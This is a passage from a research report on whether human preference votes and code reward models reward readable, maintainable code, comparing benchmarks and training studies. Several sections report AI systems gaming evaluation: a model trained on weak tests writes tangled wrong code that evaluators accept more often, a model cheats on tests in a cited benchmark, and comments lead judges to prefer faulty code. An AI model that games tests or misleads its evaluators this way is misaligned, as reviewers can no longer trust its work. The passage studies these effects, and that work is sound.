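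Companies that run public rankings now treat several of these features as distortions to remove. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, extends the LMSYS method to emoji and emotional tone, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes corrections for length, Markdown formatting and loading time. These corrections change the rankings but not the votes, so a reward model trained on the uncorrected votes would still learn the voters' taste in presentation. Wang and colleagues suspect that the English ratings in HelpSteer3-Preference favoured longer answers, because a model trained with them began to write much longer answers.

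### The reasons raters gave, and the ones they didn't

The main evidence on the other side comes from raters' own explanations. For HelpSteer2-Preference, NVIDIA's earlier dataset without coding prompts, raters explained each choice in about four sentences. Wang and colleagues had a language model check 6,618 of these explanations for mentions of factors such as how friendly or persuasive the answers were. Only 5.9% mentioned any factor they grouped as "stylistic". They took this as a sign that their instructions had kept raters focused on substance.

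That figure for style covers only ten qualities of tone, such as being polite, funny, engaging or authoritative. Length, structure and writing quality went into other groups. An explanation can count in more than one row of this table.

| What the explanation discussed | Share of explanations |
|---|---|
| Tone ("stylistic" factors) | 5.9% |
| How well structured the answer was | 13.5% |
| How concise or focused it was | 19.7% |
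| Verbosity or brevity | 23.6% |
| How well written it was | 38.0% |
| Correctness or completeness | 61.4% |

Nearly a quarter of the explanations therefore mentioned length, which is part of presentation as defined here. The guidelines instructed many raters to consider presentation. This earlier version ranked formatting third, behind following instructions and correctness but ahead of clarity. It included a sample explanation for a "slightly better" verdict, in which both answers about photosynthesis were correct but one had better style and formatting and gave additional facts.

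The 61.4% for correctness is evidence against the claim that raters cared only about appearances. Raters wrote about whether answers were right far more often than about tone, and they wrote these explanations as part of the rating task. Having to justify their choices may also have made some of them look more carefully.

But when people explain a choice, they can leave out an influence because they are unaware of it. In Copilot Arena, programmers usually accepted whichever suggestion was on top, although the order was random. Few would have given its position as their reason. A similar but much weaker pattern appears in HelpSteer2-Preference, where raters preferred the second answer in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that raters may have favoured what they read last, although stronger models may also have written more of the second answers.

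Presentation can also influence a preference that the rater attributes to correctness. If a confident explanation convinces a rater that a program handles every case, the rater might write "Response 1 is more accurate", and the analysis would count that as a vote for correctness. Something like this seems to have happened in the Stack Overflow study. Ten of the twelve participants named correctness as a main factor in their preferences, yet as a group they missed 39% of the incorrect answers, and most said the explanations had helped to convince them.

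Researchers can also miss a reason because their survey didn't ask about it. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compares what people say is important in AI answers with what they reward when they see them. Participants rated the importance of qualities such as coherence, factual content and safety, but the survey had no item about length, so the researchers could only measure length in the answers themselves. Finding reasons in free text is also error-prone, and the researchers' method for flagging remarks about length or formatting was right only 75% to 80% of the time. Wang and colleagues asked a language model yes-or-no questions, which may have led to similar mistakes in either direction.

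### Comments can help or mislead

Comments are the hardest part of presentation to judge, because they sit inside the program but don't affect what it does. A good one can make the code much easier to maintain. In program B, the express surcharge of 10 is hidden in one branch as part of the number 15. A short comment would reveal it:

```python
return 15  # standard fee (5) + express surcharge (10)
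```

With the comment, a programmer who searched for "10" to raise the surcharge would also find this line. The comment makes the next change safer without improving the code's structure. A rater who preferred the commented version would be rewarding maintainability, even though the comment is only presentation.

Now take a faulty version of the same program:

```python
if member:
    return 0  # members get free delivery
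```

The shop charges members 10 for express delivery, so this code is wrong. The comment sounds like one of the shop's rules and matches the line beside it, so the code looks right. A rater who checks the code against the comment instead of the original request will miss the mistake. Other comments are harmless but add nothing, such as "Check whether the customer is a member" next to the line "if member".

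Liu and colleagues tested how comments affect automated judges. Their CodeFavor method trains language models to choose the better of two programs. They removed comments from the training examples, partly because comments written by a model may let faulty code "sound right". They then tested two of the trained models on the 660 correctness pairs in CodePrefBench, with and without their comments.

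| CodeFavor model | Correct choices without comments | Correct choices with comments |
|---|---|---|
| Built on Mistral Nemo (12 billion parameters) | 63.0% | 59.1% |
| Built on Mistral 7B (7 billion parameters) | 59.5% | 53.3% |

Accuracy fell by 3.9 percentage points for the larger model and 6.2 points for the smaller one (relative drops of 6.2% and 10.4%). Since guessing would score 50%, the comments removed about 30% of the larger model's advantage over guessing and 65% of the smaller one's. The models' judgements of efficiency and security barely changed.

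This experiment tested models, so it can't show that comments misled human raters. It also doesn't fully settle how comments affect models, because the models had never seen comments in their CodeFavor training and part of the drop may come from unfamiliar input. When Liu and colleagues trained new models with comments and tested them with comments, the larger one did even worse on correctness (52.1%), but the smaller one did slightly better than the original (60.5%). Average accuracy across correctness, efficiency and security fell for both.

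Another possible explanation is that people wrote the correct programs and language models wrote the faulty ones. If the models commented more heavily than the people did, any preference for comments would have biased the judge towards the wrong program. Liu and colleagues similarly suspect that language models favour comments in the style they would write themselves. Human raters might not share this bias.

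The human evidence doesn't show whether comments hide faults from people. The developers in Liu and colleagues' study judged these pairs without comments, and the experts in the 2026 preference study compared heavier and lighter commenting only on programs that solved the same problem. People may well trust a confident comment as they trust a confident explanation, but that is an inference from studies of prose.

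### Surface and structure

Comments, names and layout are surface signs of readability. A programmer can see them within a few lines and change them without reorganising the program. Structure is how the program divides its work, including its modularity, coupling (how much one part depends on the details of another) and duplication. To judge structure, a rater often has to compare distant parts of the code or imagine a future change.

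In the delivery-fee example, surface and structure are easy to separate. Renaming program A's functions to "f", "g" and "h" and its constants to "X", "Y" and "Z" would make it much harder to read, but each pricing rule would still be in one place. Adding neat comments and named constants to program B would make it look much more professional, but its rules would still be spread over nested conditions. Most people would probably prefer the improved B at first sight, and they might be right to, since cryptic names are a real obstacle. But the damaged A would be easier to repair once someone had worked out what each part did. A code editor can rename a function everywhere in seconds, whereas untangling B means checking that every fee is still correct.

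The studies so far provide very uneven evidence on what people responded to:

| Feature | Evidence from people |
|---|---|
| Length of the answer or code | Longer answers and suggestions won more votes, including on coding tasks |
| Formatting around the code | It won votes in general conversation, but bold text did little for coding answers |
| Comments | NVIDIA told raters to consider them; experts' preferences varied widely |
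| Names and layout | Naming was related to developers' readability ratings, but no vote analysis isolated either feature |
| Modularity | Experts disagreed almost as much as random voters, even after reading how the programs differed |
| Coupling and duplication | None of these studies estimated their effect on votes |

The measured influences are mostly at the top of the table, and the qualities that make a large program easy to change are at the bottom. This is partly because of what researchers could count. Software can count tokens and bold phrases in a hundred thousand answers, but duplicated business rules are much harder to detect automatically. Raters may therefore have cared about structure without anyone recording it.

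Good naming and good structure also overlap to some extent, which makes the popular assumption more plausible than it might seem. A programmer can only give a pricing rule a good name after putting it in its own function or constant. Raters who liked names such as "base_fee" and "EXPRESS_SURCHARGE" would therefore have favoured program A, which was also better structured, even though they may never have examined its structure. But they would also have favoured a program with good names and three copies of every rule.

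Researchers could separate these influences by making four versions of each program that combine good or bad surface with good or bad structure. All four would have to pass the same tests and come with the same explanation. Raters would compare them without being told how they differed, since a note about modularity makes people look for it. By Lee's formula, the researchers would need about 263 votes on pairs with the same surface to detect a 60:40 preference for better structure. Pairs in which one program had only good structure and the other only good surface would show which of the two raters prefer.

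## Can reward models trained on preferences recognise readable code?

Reward models trained on preferences can recognise readable code up to a point. When a developer has tidied up a file, the best general-purpose reward models score the tidier version above the original about three times in four. It is much less clear whether they learned this from human raters. A reward model trained on engineers' judgments of thousands of coding answers does worse than several others. Another, trained on test results, does nearly as well as the best general-purpose models because it started as a copy of one of them.

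### Pairs from merged commits

The main measurement comes from Themis-CodeRewardBench, which Paul and colleagues released in May 2026. It contains 8,866 pairs of programs in eight programming languages. Each pair tests one quality: correctness, speed, memory use, security, or readability and maintainability (a single category). A reward model scores the two programs separately and gets the pair right if it gives the better program the higher score. Random guessing would get 50% of pairs right.

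Of the 1,499 readability and maintainability pairs, 1,371 come from GitHub, a site where developers share code. Developers there record each change as a commit, with a short message about its purpose. The file before the commit serves as the worse program and the file after it as the better one. Paul and colleagues chose the commits in several steps:

1. They looked for commits that changed a single file and resembled known improvements in readability or maintainability. The search terms behind their classifier include "deeply nest", "dead code", "remove hardcod" and "split function".
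2. They kept commits from June 2019 to January 2021 that a project had merged, meaning accepted into its main code, and had not undone later. Small or inactive projects did not qualify.
3. Several language models read both versions and the commit message. They rated how far the change improved the quality in question and whether it did anything else. Commits with a mixed or unclear purpose dropped out.
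4. A language model wrote a request that either version could plausibly answer, because a reward model needs a prompt.

Suppose a developer at the shop replaced program B with program A and described the change as "Split up pricing rules, remove hardcoded fees". If the project merged the change and the language models' assessments matched the description, the benchmark would include the pair, with A as the better program.

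The verdict comes from the developer who made the change, the maintainers who accepted it and the language models that checked it, not from raters comparing the two versions. In one respect this is better evidence than a rating, because the developers had to go on working with the code. But language models, not tests, checked the commit pairs, so the two versions may also behave differently. Paul and colleagues acknowledge that changes to other qualities often coincide with changes to what the code does. The pairs therefore only approximate a comparison between two equally correct programs.

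The other 128 pairs come from an older dataset, NoFunEval. In each, an automatic checker called CodeQL found a maintainability problem in a Python file, and a later commit fixed it.

### Seven reward models

Paul and colleagues tested around 50 reward models. The table shows seven that learned from different kinds of labels, with the percentage of pairs each got right.

| Reward model | Source of the labels | Correctness | Readability and maintainability |
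|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | Not established | 87.7 | 75.5 |
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward | People | 88.8 | 65.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | People and language models | 87.3 | 75.1 |
| AceCodeRM-7B | Tests | 82.5 | 59.4 |
| AceCodeRM-32B | Tests | 73.7 | 46.4 |
| CodeScaler-8B | Tests, starting from the Skywork model | 87.4 | 73.5 |
| Themis-RM-32B | Mixed, including merged commits | 94.3 | 87.6 |

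With 1,499 pairs, chance alone can move a score of 75% by about two points either way, so Athene, Skywork and CodeScaler are roughly level on readability. Themis-RM-32B scores far higher, but Paul and colleagues built it themselves and trained it partly on commits they had selected in the same way as the test pairs. Those commits came from other projects and earlier years, so the model was trained on similar examples but not on the test pairs themselves.

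Every model except Themis-RM-32B seems much worse at readability than at correctness. Much of that gap comes from the choice of pairs. About two-thirds of the correctness pairs are solutions to programming contest problems, which most reward models handle well. Comparing commits with commits gives a different picture:

| Reward model | Commits that fix bugs | Commits that improve readability | CodeQL pairs |
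|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 79.9 | 77.5 | 53.9 |
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 75.8 | 67.2 | 50.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 77.5 | 77.0 | 54.7 |
| AceCodeRM-7B | 65.1 | 60.1 | 52.3 |
| AceCodeRM-32B | 43.2 | 47.9 | 29.7 |
| CodeScaler-8B | 75.9 | 75.0 | 57.0 |
| Themis-RM-32B | 93.2 | 90.2 | 59.4 |

Skywork and CodeScaler recognise readability improvements in commits about as often as bug fixes. This supports the idea that reward models contain a readability signal, but they may be responding to something more general. Athene scores between 73.5% and 79.9% on all five kinds of commit, including those that save memory or close a security hole. A single tendency to favour the more finished-looking version of a file could produce scores like these without a separate readability signal.

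The CodeQL results are another reason for caution. With only 128 pairs, a model that guessed could easily score anywhere between 41% and 59%, and most of the seven models scored in that range. Themis-RM-32B falls from 90% on readability commits to 59% here, so little of what it learned from commits carried over to problems an automatic checker found. Some of these fixes may change only a line or two in a long file, making them hard to notice, but a programmer maintaining the file would still want them.

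### Who supplied the labels

The Nemotron model has the clearest link to human ratings of code. Its documentation, NVIDIA's *Llama 3.3 Nemotron 70B Reward* (2025), cites the HelpSteer3-Preference paper for training details. It also lists the same scores on two tests of reward models, 79.9% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, that Wang and colleagues report for their English reward model. They trained that model on the general, scientific and coding parts of HelpSteer3-Preference, with coding making up about 27% of the training samples.

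*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a collection of 40 million preference pairs, 26 million of them curated. People supervised the quality of the labels, and language models under human guidance extended the process to a scale that people could not have managed alone.

The AceCodeRM models learned from test results. According to *ACECODER* (2025), a coding model wrote 16 answers to each question for *AceCodeRM-7B*, and results on automatically generated tests determined which answer in a pair was labelled better. This produced about 300,000 pairs from 46,618 questions. A program's structure could influence a label only if it affected the test results.

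*CODESCALER* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also used tests, but more strictly. It collected programs that a language model wrote while learning to solve about 24,000 verified problems, and ranked programs that passed every test above those that failed any. It also added pairs in which the lower-ranked program was a solution to a different problem, so that the reward model would learn to check whether the code matched the request.

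Themis-RM learned from about 354,000 pairs of code. About 127,000 came from merged commits, and most of the rest from code search data, contest solutions, and programs where language models had inserted bugs or security flaws. Before that, Paul and colleagues trained it on about 110,000 general preference pairs, a few of which did record human votes.

It is unclear whether people or language models labelled the preference pairs used to train the Athene reward model. In *Athene 70B Preview* (2024), the documentation for a related chat model, Nexusflow thanks Meta AI and the open-source community for datasets and base models, but this doesn't settle the question. Athene's 75.5% is therefore not evidence for or against human ratings.

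### Did people supply the sense of readability?

Skywork's model learned partly from human preferences and scores 75% on readability, while AceCodeRM-7B learned from tests and scores 59%. The two are less than five points apart on correctness, so it looks as if human preferences supplied a readability signal that tests could not.

People supplied the Nemotron model's labels, and those who rated code had to consider comments and coding style. Yet of the five 70-billion-parameter reward models in the benchmark, Nemotron scores highest on correctness and lowest on readability. Skywork's model scores nine points higher on readability with about a ninth of the parameters.

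One possible reason is that reward models score longer answers higher. Wang and colleagues tested their English model on RM-Bench, which pairs right and wrong answers that vary in detail and formatting. When both answers were concise, the model scored the right one higher 84.6% of the time. When the wrong answer was longer, this fell to 59.8%. Many maintainability commits shorten a file by removing dead code, unused variables or duplication, so a reward model with this bias would tend to score the old, untidy version higher. Comparing the benchmark results for commits that added code with those for commits that removed it would test this explanation.

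Wang and colleagues offer some evidence that their raters' views on style reached a reward model. They trained one on the coding samples alone, and it did poorly on the coding parts of RM-Bench (65.5%) and JudgeBench (54.8%), where only correctness counts. They suggest that it had learned to reward comments and style as well. The same model scored 94.0% on RM-Bench pairs in which the right answer was also longer or better formatted, but only 52.2% when the wrong answer had those advantages. These two figures also cover chat, maths and safety questions, so they are better evidence that the model rewards presentation than that it rewards readable code. Paul and colleagues did not include the coding-only model in their comparison, and it might have done better on readability than the English model.

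CodeScaler appears to contradict the simple explanation from the other side, since it learned from tests and still gets 73.5%. But Zhu and colleagues did not start from an ordinary language model. They took Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which already had a score of 75.1%, and continued training it on their own pairs. They did the same with two smaller Skywork models:

| Size | Skywork, readability | CodeScaler, readability | Change |
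|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 75.1 | 73.5 | −1.6 |
| 4 billion | 74.4 | 72.1 | −2.3 |
| 1.7 billion | 68.8 | 67.4 | −1.4 |

CodeScaler therefore inherited its readability score. Training for three passes over the test-labelled pairs lowered the score slightly at every model size, which suggests that a general reward model can keep most of its sensitivity to readability while learning about correctness. It provides no evidence that training on test results produces this sensitivity.

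### One language model, five kinds of training

Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model, CodeScaler and Themis-RM-8B all descend from Qwen3-8B, an open language model. Paul and colleagues also trained versions of Themis-RM-8B on only one kind of code preference, which makes it possible to compare how different data affect the same starting model.

| Reward model based on Qwen3-8B | Correctness | Readability and maintainability |
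|---|---|---|
| Themis-RM-8B, correctness pairs only | 90.3 | 62.3 |
| Themis-RM-8B, readability and maintainability pairs only | 76.6 | 71.1 |
| CodeScaler-8B | 87.4 | 73.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 87.3 | 75.1 |
| Themis-RM-8B, all pairs | 91.8 | 86.1 |

The reward model trained on correctness pairs scored 62.3% on readability, well above guessing. It did better than the models trained only on speed, memory or security. Learning to recognise correct code may help a model recognise readable code, perhaps because careful programmers tend to produce both. However, the correctness pairs included bug fixes that developers had committed, and developers may tidy the surrounding lines when they fix a bug, so the result doesn't show how well a model trained only on test-based labels would recognise readable code.

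Training on Skywork's broad preference data gave a score 13 points higher than training on the correctness pairs. This is probably the benchmark's best evidence for the popular assumption, since it suggests that learning what makes an answer good in general also teaches a model something about good code. But the 13 points can't all be credited to human raters, because language models also helped produce Skywork's labels and its collection was many times larger than Themis's.

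Surprisingly, the model trained only on readability and maintainability pairs scored 71.1% on those qualities, lower than Skywork's general model. Adding pairs about correctness, speed, memory and security raised its score to 86.1%. Paul and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the qualities support one another in training, but part of the gain may simply come from training on more pairs. In either case, a model's readability score is a poor guide to whether anyone labelled its training data for readability.

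### What the language model already knew

A reward model starts from a language model that has already been trained on public code, style guides, programming tutorials and arguments about how to name things. The preference labels may only connect some of this knowledge to a score.

Two reward models for mathematics, AceMath-72B-RM and Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, provide a rough check. They were trained to judge solutions to maths problems, so their labels are unlikely to have taught them much about function names or nested conditions. They still got 59.2% and 57.4% of the readability and maintainability pairs right, modest scores that chance would rarely produce over 1,499 pairs. AceCodeRM-7B scored about the same, at 59.4%, which suggests that its small advantage over guessing may come from its underlying model.

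AceCodeRM-7B started from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, which had already been trained to answer coding requests. If that training used human or automated preferences, AceCodeRM-7B could have inherited some of them, even though all its new labels came from tests. The same problem affects any reward model that starts from a finished assistant, including the Nemotron model.

AceCodeRM-32B's result is hard to explain on this account. A larger language model should be better at judging code, but this one scored the old version of the file above the improved one slightly more often than the reverse. Reward models that write their scores as text often fall below 50% because they give both programs the same score, but AceCodeRM-32B produces a fine-grained number, so ties are an unlikely cause. Zhu and colleagues found that it did better than the 7B version on the coding part of RM-Bench (72.1% against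 66.9%), but Paul and colleagues report that both AceCodeRM models scored below 24% on the original RewardBench, where guessing gives 50%. Such strange results may reflect a difference in how the two teams ran the models, and they make AceCodeRM weak evidence about what reward models learn from tests.

Reward models could also score the improved code higher because it is familiar, without detecting that it is more readable. The benchmark's commits date from 2021 or earlier and the projects had kept the changes, so a later copy of a project would contain the improved file and not the old one. Language models trained on public code may therefore have been trained on the improved version more often, and a reward model might score it higher because the text is more predictable. Nobody has measured how much this affects scores for these pairs.

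An experiment could separate these influences. Researchers would train four reward models on the same program pairs, starting each from the same language model with no preference training. The labels would come from people for the first, a language model for the second and automated tests for the third. The fourth would get random labels, to measure how much readability it could recognise without useful labels. Comparing all four on recent, unpublished commits would show what the human labels added.

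### Recognising readable code and rewarding it

Even a perfect readability score on this benchmark would not show how much readability counts when a reward model judges ordinary answers. The benchmark records only which program got the higher score, so a margin of 0.01 counts the same as a margin of 5.

A reward model can recognise readable code perfectly even if readability rarely changes which program it scores higher. For example, a model might give 5 points for a correct program, 1 for good presentation and 0.1 for readable code. If two programs differ only in readability, the readable one always scores higher, so the model gets 100% of such pairs right. But a readable program with plain presentation loses by 0.9 to a messy one with good presentation, and a readable program with a bug loses by 4.9 to a messy one without a bug.

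Even when judging correctness, a reward model can do well on closely matched pairs and poorly on more varied code. One set of pairs in the benchmark consists of correct programs and copies into which people had inserted a bug. Athene chose the correct program 98.9% of the time. Paul and colleagues then gave the reward models 40 solutions to each contest problem, written by several language models, and checked how well they ranked fully correct solutions in the top ten. On Python problems, Athene scored 29.3%, compared with 91.4% for the much smaller Skywork model. The solutions differed in many ways at once, and Athene's ranking had little to do with which of them worked. Reward models could overlook readability in the same way, and a test that varied only readability would not reveal it.

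Paul and colleagues also tested the models on pairs of correct and incorrect programs that other researchers had altered with tricks for fooling automated judges. Skywork picked the correct program in 57.7% of the Python pairs and Athene in 54.5%. CodeScaler, which is Skywork with further training on test results, did so in 75.4%. The general-purpose models that did best on readability commits were therefore easy to mislead about whether code worked. Their apparent ability to recognise readable code may partly be a preference for code that looks polished.

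Zhu and colleagues report that, on programs from one of their training runs, CodeScaler gave correct solutions an average score of 10.9 and incorrect ones 3.8, a gap of about 7. A 60:40 preference for the cleaner of two programs would correspond to a gap of 0.41, less than 6% of that. Nobody has published the actual size of CodeScaler's bonus for readable code, which could be larger or smaller than this.

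CodeScaler's mistakes suggest that the bonus does not always go to well-organised programs. Zhu and colleagues examined groups of answers in which the highest-scoring program was wrong or the lowest-scoring one was correct. Wrong programs that ranked first were 28% longer than correct programs that ranked first. Correct programs that ranked last were about half as long as wrong programs that ranked last, and were 32% more likely to be divided into several functions. Zhu and colleagues conclude that CodeScaler undervalues concise, well-structured solutions. Their analysis covers only 166 correct programs that ranked last, all chosen because the score had failed, so it does not show how CodeScaler scores modular code in general. But program A, which is shorter than B and split into three functions, has both features associated with undeserved low scores.

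One example shows how comments can mislead the reward model CodeScaler. The task was to count the swaps needed to move all the black balls in a row to the right. CodeScaler gave a score of 3.97 to a correct 278-character solution without comments. It gave 7.53 to a 661-character solution that explained almost every step in comments but wrongly moved the black balls to the left. By the usual formula for turning reward gaps into probabilities, CodeScaler's scores gave the wrong program a 97% probability of being better.

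A small bonus for readability can still have a large effect when answers otherwise score the same. Zhu and colleagues used GRPO, which divides each answer's distance from the group's average score by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much the scores vary. Suppose eight correct answers differ only in that four are readable and four are not. If readability earns a bonus of d, each score is d/2 from the average and the standard deviation is also d/2, so the readable answers end up at +1 and the others at −1, whether d is 5 or 0.05.

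Real answers to the same prompt also differ in length, comments and method, which increases the standard deviation of their scores. If that standard deviation is about 2 points, a readability bonus of 0.1 points puts the readable answers only about 0.05 standard deviations ahead on average. The size of the bonus relative to this variation is what matters, and the benchmark does not measure it.

The instructions given to a reward model can also change the balance between readability and correctness. Themis-RM accepts a description of the quality it should judge. When Paul and colleagues named only the relevant quality, the 8-billion-parameter version got 86.1% of the readability and maintainability pairs right. When they listed all the qualities together, as a developer who wanted a single overall score might do, this fell to 82.5%, while accuracy on correctness fell by less than a percentage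 point. However, these pairs did not require a choice between readability and correctness. A direct test would pair a readable program that fails a rare case with a messy one that handles it, and report which scored higher and by how much.

Zhu and colleagues then used CodeScaler as a training reward. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with it solved an average of 38.6% of problems across four benchmarks, compared with 37.0% for the same model trained with a test-based reward. The benchmarks measure only whether programs pass tests, so the comparison cannot show whether CodeScaler's preference for readable code, inherited from Skywork, changed how the model wrote code.

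## What happens to code when a model is trained against human-like checking?

Unlike the CodeScaler study, the earlier *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) examined how a model organised its code after training. It found that the model's wrong programs convinced people more often and were harder to read than before. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the common name for preference training with a reward model. In the programming part of the study, however, the reward came from two automated tests and included no human ratings, so the result doesn't show that human ratings made the code worse, despite the paper's title.

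### Two easy tests in place of a rater

Wen and colleagues wanted a reward that imitated how people check code, but they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. So they ran a pilot study to see how programmers check a program. The participants often wrote small tests, on average 2.4 per program, and avoided complicated inputs such as very large numbers or long strings. Based on this habit, the researchers gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem and 0 if it didn't. They counted a test as simple if many of the starting model's attempts passed it.

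The problems came from APPS, a collection of programming exercises with an average of 34 tests each. The researchers trained DeepSeek-Coder-7B, an open coding model, to imitate APPS's reference solutions, and then used reinforcement learning on 2,165 problems.

For the delivery-fee task, the two simplest tests might be a small standard order from a member, which costs 0, and the same order from a non-member, which costs 5. This function passes both:

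```python
def delivery_fee(total, member, express):
    return 0 if member else 5
```

It would earn the full reward, at least as much as Programs A and B, even though it returns the right fee for only three of the eight combinations of membership, speed and order size.

The researchers later compared their two-test reward with the verdicts of participants in the main experiment. The correlation was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between two people's verdicts, so the two tests predicted a person's verdict almost as well as another person did. The full set of tests is a better measure of correctness, but its correlation with people's verdicts was only 0.49.

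These figures leave room for evaluators to have done more than run two tests. If two evaluators correlate at 0.63, a reward that captured everything they had in common would correlate with each of them at about 0.79, the square root of 0.63. By that standard, the two tests account for a little over half of what the evaluators shared (0.59²/0.63 ≈ 0.55). The rest could include harder tests, mistakes they spotted by reading, or how clear the code was.

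### What the evaluators accepted

The ten evaluators were university students, mainly in computer science and electronic engineering, with Python experience. Wen and colleagues had hired twenty people and dropped those who cheated or made careless mistakes in a training round. Evaluators had ten minutes per program to decide whether it was correct. They could write tests and run the code, and they didn't know which model had written it. They had a financial incentive to be accurate, since a verdict given with full confidence paid $9 if correct and $1 if wrong.

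The sample covered 250 problems. After training, the evaluators' approval rate rose by 14.3 percentage points, although the share of correct programs barely changed. Their verdicts were wrong 45.7% of the time, up from 31.3%. On problems that both models got wrong, the evaluators accepted 47.9% of the trained model's programs, compared with 29.6% of the starting model's.

Nine of the ten evaluators made more mistakes on the trained model's programs. With so few people, this result is only just statistically significant (p = 0.049). The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, so a lack of effort doesn't explain the extra mistakes.

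The evaluators' tests were part of the problem, because some of the trained model's wrong programs passed all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, while the starting model's wrong programs typically failed the first. The trained model had not seen these tests in training, but people tend to think of similar ones. It was also less likely than before to make mistakes that evaluators look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

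### Fewer functions and more branches

In one printed example, both models' programs were wrong. The starting model put its main logic into a function named "check", where evaluators could easily find the error. The trained model wrote nested loops and conditions without any helper functions. Evaluators put more effort into testing that program, and it passed all their tests. But it passed only 26.8% of the APPS tests, while the program they rejected passed 58.3%.

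Wen and colleagues looked for the same pattern across the incorrect programs, using two measures. The trained model's incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and higher cyclomatic complexity, which is the number of independent paths through a program. Thomas McCabe proposed the measure in 1976. To calculate it for one function, draw the code as a diagram with N blocks joined by E arrows:

complexity = E − N + 2

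For ordinary code, this equals the number of yes-or-no decisions plus one. Program B has five conditions, so its complexity is 6. In program A, "delivery_fee" has no decisions and scores 1, and "express_fee" has one and scores 2. "base_fee" scores 3 because tools usually count the "or" in its condition as a second decision.

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Functions | 3 | 1 |
| Total complexity | 6 | 6 |
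| Average per function | 2 | 6 |

A and B have the same total and differ only in the average per function. So the average can rise just because a model stops using helper functions, even if the number of decisions stays the same. If Wen and colleagues averaged over functions, their two findings may partly be the same finding.

Cyclomatic complexity also misses much of what makes code hard to read. Five conditions in a row score the same as five nested conditions, and names don't affect the score. Still, the examples are consistent with the scores. In another pair, evaluators noticed from the clear structure of the starting model's program that it had missed a condition, but they struggled to follow the trained model's control flow and relied on tests instead.

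### Why did the code become harder to read?

Like any test-based reward, the two tests didn't directly reward tangled code, so the change must have been a side effect. One plausible explanation is that a model can pass easy tests by adding special cases instead of finding a general solution, and these add branches.

Wen and colleagues trained a second model that could have tested this explanation. This model earned a reward only if its program passed all of a problem's tests, and the evaluators judged its answers to 160 of the 250 problems. This time correctness improved, and the rate at which evaluators accepted wrong programs rose much less than under the two-test reward. The evaluators also became more confident, and their confidence matched their accuracy more closely.

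However, the researchers report only approval, errors and confidence for this second model, not its helper functions or cyclomatic complexity. If its code was as tangled as the first model's, reinforcement learning on tests may produce tangled code in general. If its code stayed modular, the weakness of the two tests is a more likely cause of the first model's tangled code.

The experiment also gives little evidence on whether people's votes can reward readable code. The evaluators judged only whether a program was correct, and nobody asked them which program they would rather maintain. A readability signal would be a preference between equally correct programs, but the readability figures cover incorrect ones, which can differ in how they fail as well as in how they are written.

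The experiment shows how asking people only about correctness could discourage clear code. Mistakes are easier to find in clear code, so a model that often makes them could earn more approval by writing obscure code. When a program is correct, clarity probably earns more approval, because an evaluator who can follow the code has more reason to trust it.

Let c be the share of a model's programs that are correct. Suppose that writing clearly raises the approval rate of correct programs by g and lowers that of wrong programs by h. The overall change in approval is then

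cg − (1 − c)h

With invented values of 10 percentage points for both g and h, a model that solves 35% of its problems loses 3 points of approval by writing clearly, while one that solves 90% gains 8. The real gap of 18.3 points between the two models' wrong programs doesn't give us h, because those programs also differed in how many of the evaluators' tests they passed. But the formula suggests that the incentive to write obscure code was strongest when models were weak, and that it should fade or reverse as they improve.

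### A flaw in the training setup

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the experiment's code and found another possible reason for the tangled programs. During training, about a third of the problem descriptions were cut off because they were too long, and the model could write at most 384 tokens per answer. A program cut off at that limit fails its tests, so the limit may have encouraged the model to write denser code, which people find harder to follow.

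This could explain the missing helper functions, since each one takes tokens to define and call. It explains the extra branches less well, because they also take up tokens, unless complexity rose only because the helper functions disappeared. The shortened descriptions might account for some of the branches, since a model given a problem with the end cut off may add conditions for cases that the missing text would have ruled out.

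Chandna and colleagues also tried to replicate the other half of the study, in which a model answered questions about long stories. They found that in more than 86% of cases, the shortened story didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model never received the story. When they supplied the full story to both models, switched to a newer language model and improved the prompts, accuracy rose above 70% and the misleading behaviour they had reproduced in simulation disappeared.

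The critics didn't retrain the programming model or repeat any of the human evaluations, so the result for code has been neither replicated nor refuted. They would be somewhat surprised if the length limits explained most of the result. The original researchers replied that popular training software often shortens text in this way.

The programming model was also small, even for 2024, but larger models can still exploit weak tests. Kadam cites a benchmark designed to detect programs that give tests special treatment, on which GPT-5 cheated in 76% of tasks. That result is evidence about cheating on tests, not about the code's readability.

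### Real votes on technical answers

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, did use human judgements as a training signal. They took 100,000 pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, the family of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow, and treated the answer with more upvotes as preferred. They trained a reward model on these pairs and used it to train a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama, Meta's open language model.

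The average answer grew from 203 to 257 tokens, and could hardly have grown further because the answers were already close to the length limit. In the voting data, the longer answer had won 59.6% of the time. A reward model that learned nothing else would give the longer answer a bonus of ln(0.596/0.404), or about 0.39, almost the same as program A's 0.41 from the imaginary 60:40 vote. In this real case, a modest but consistent lean towards longer answers in people's votes probably helped to make the model's answers longer.

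Length explained only part of the improvement in reward. Singhal and colleagues grouped the answers into length bands of 20 tokens and compared answers within each band. With length held roughly constant, 53.4% of the improvement remained on the Stack Exchange data, compared with only 2% on a dataset of general questions with human ratings. The model therefore learned something besides length from the Stack Exchange votes, perhaps including how to write better code. But the researchers measured whole answers and did not examine the structure of any programs in them, and some of the questions weren't about programming.

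One of the printed examples shows how hard it is to tell whether votes reward readable code. The question is about writing a loop with the C preprocessor, which rewrites C code before it is compiled. After training, the model's answer is longer, contains more code and recommends an approach because it "increases its readability". A reader might upvote that remark whether or not the code is more readable.

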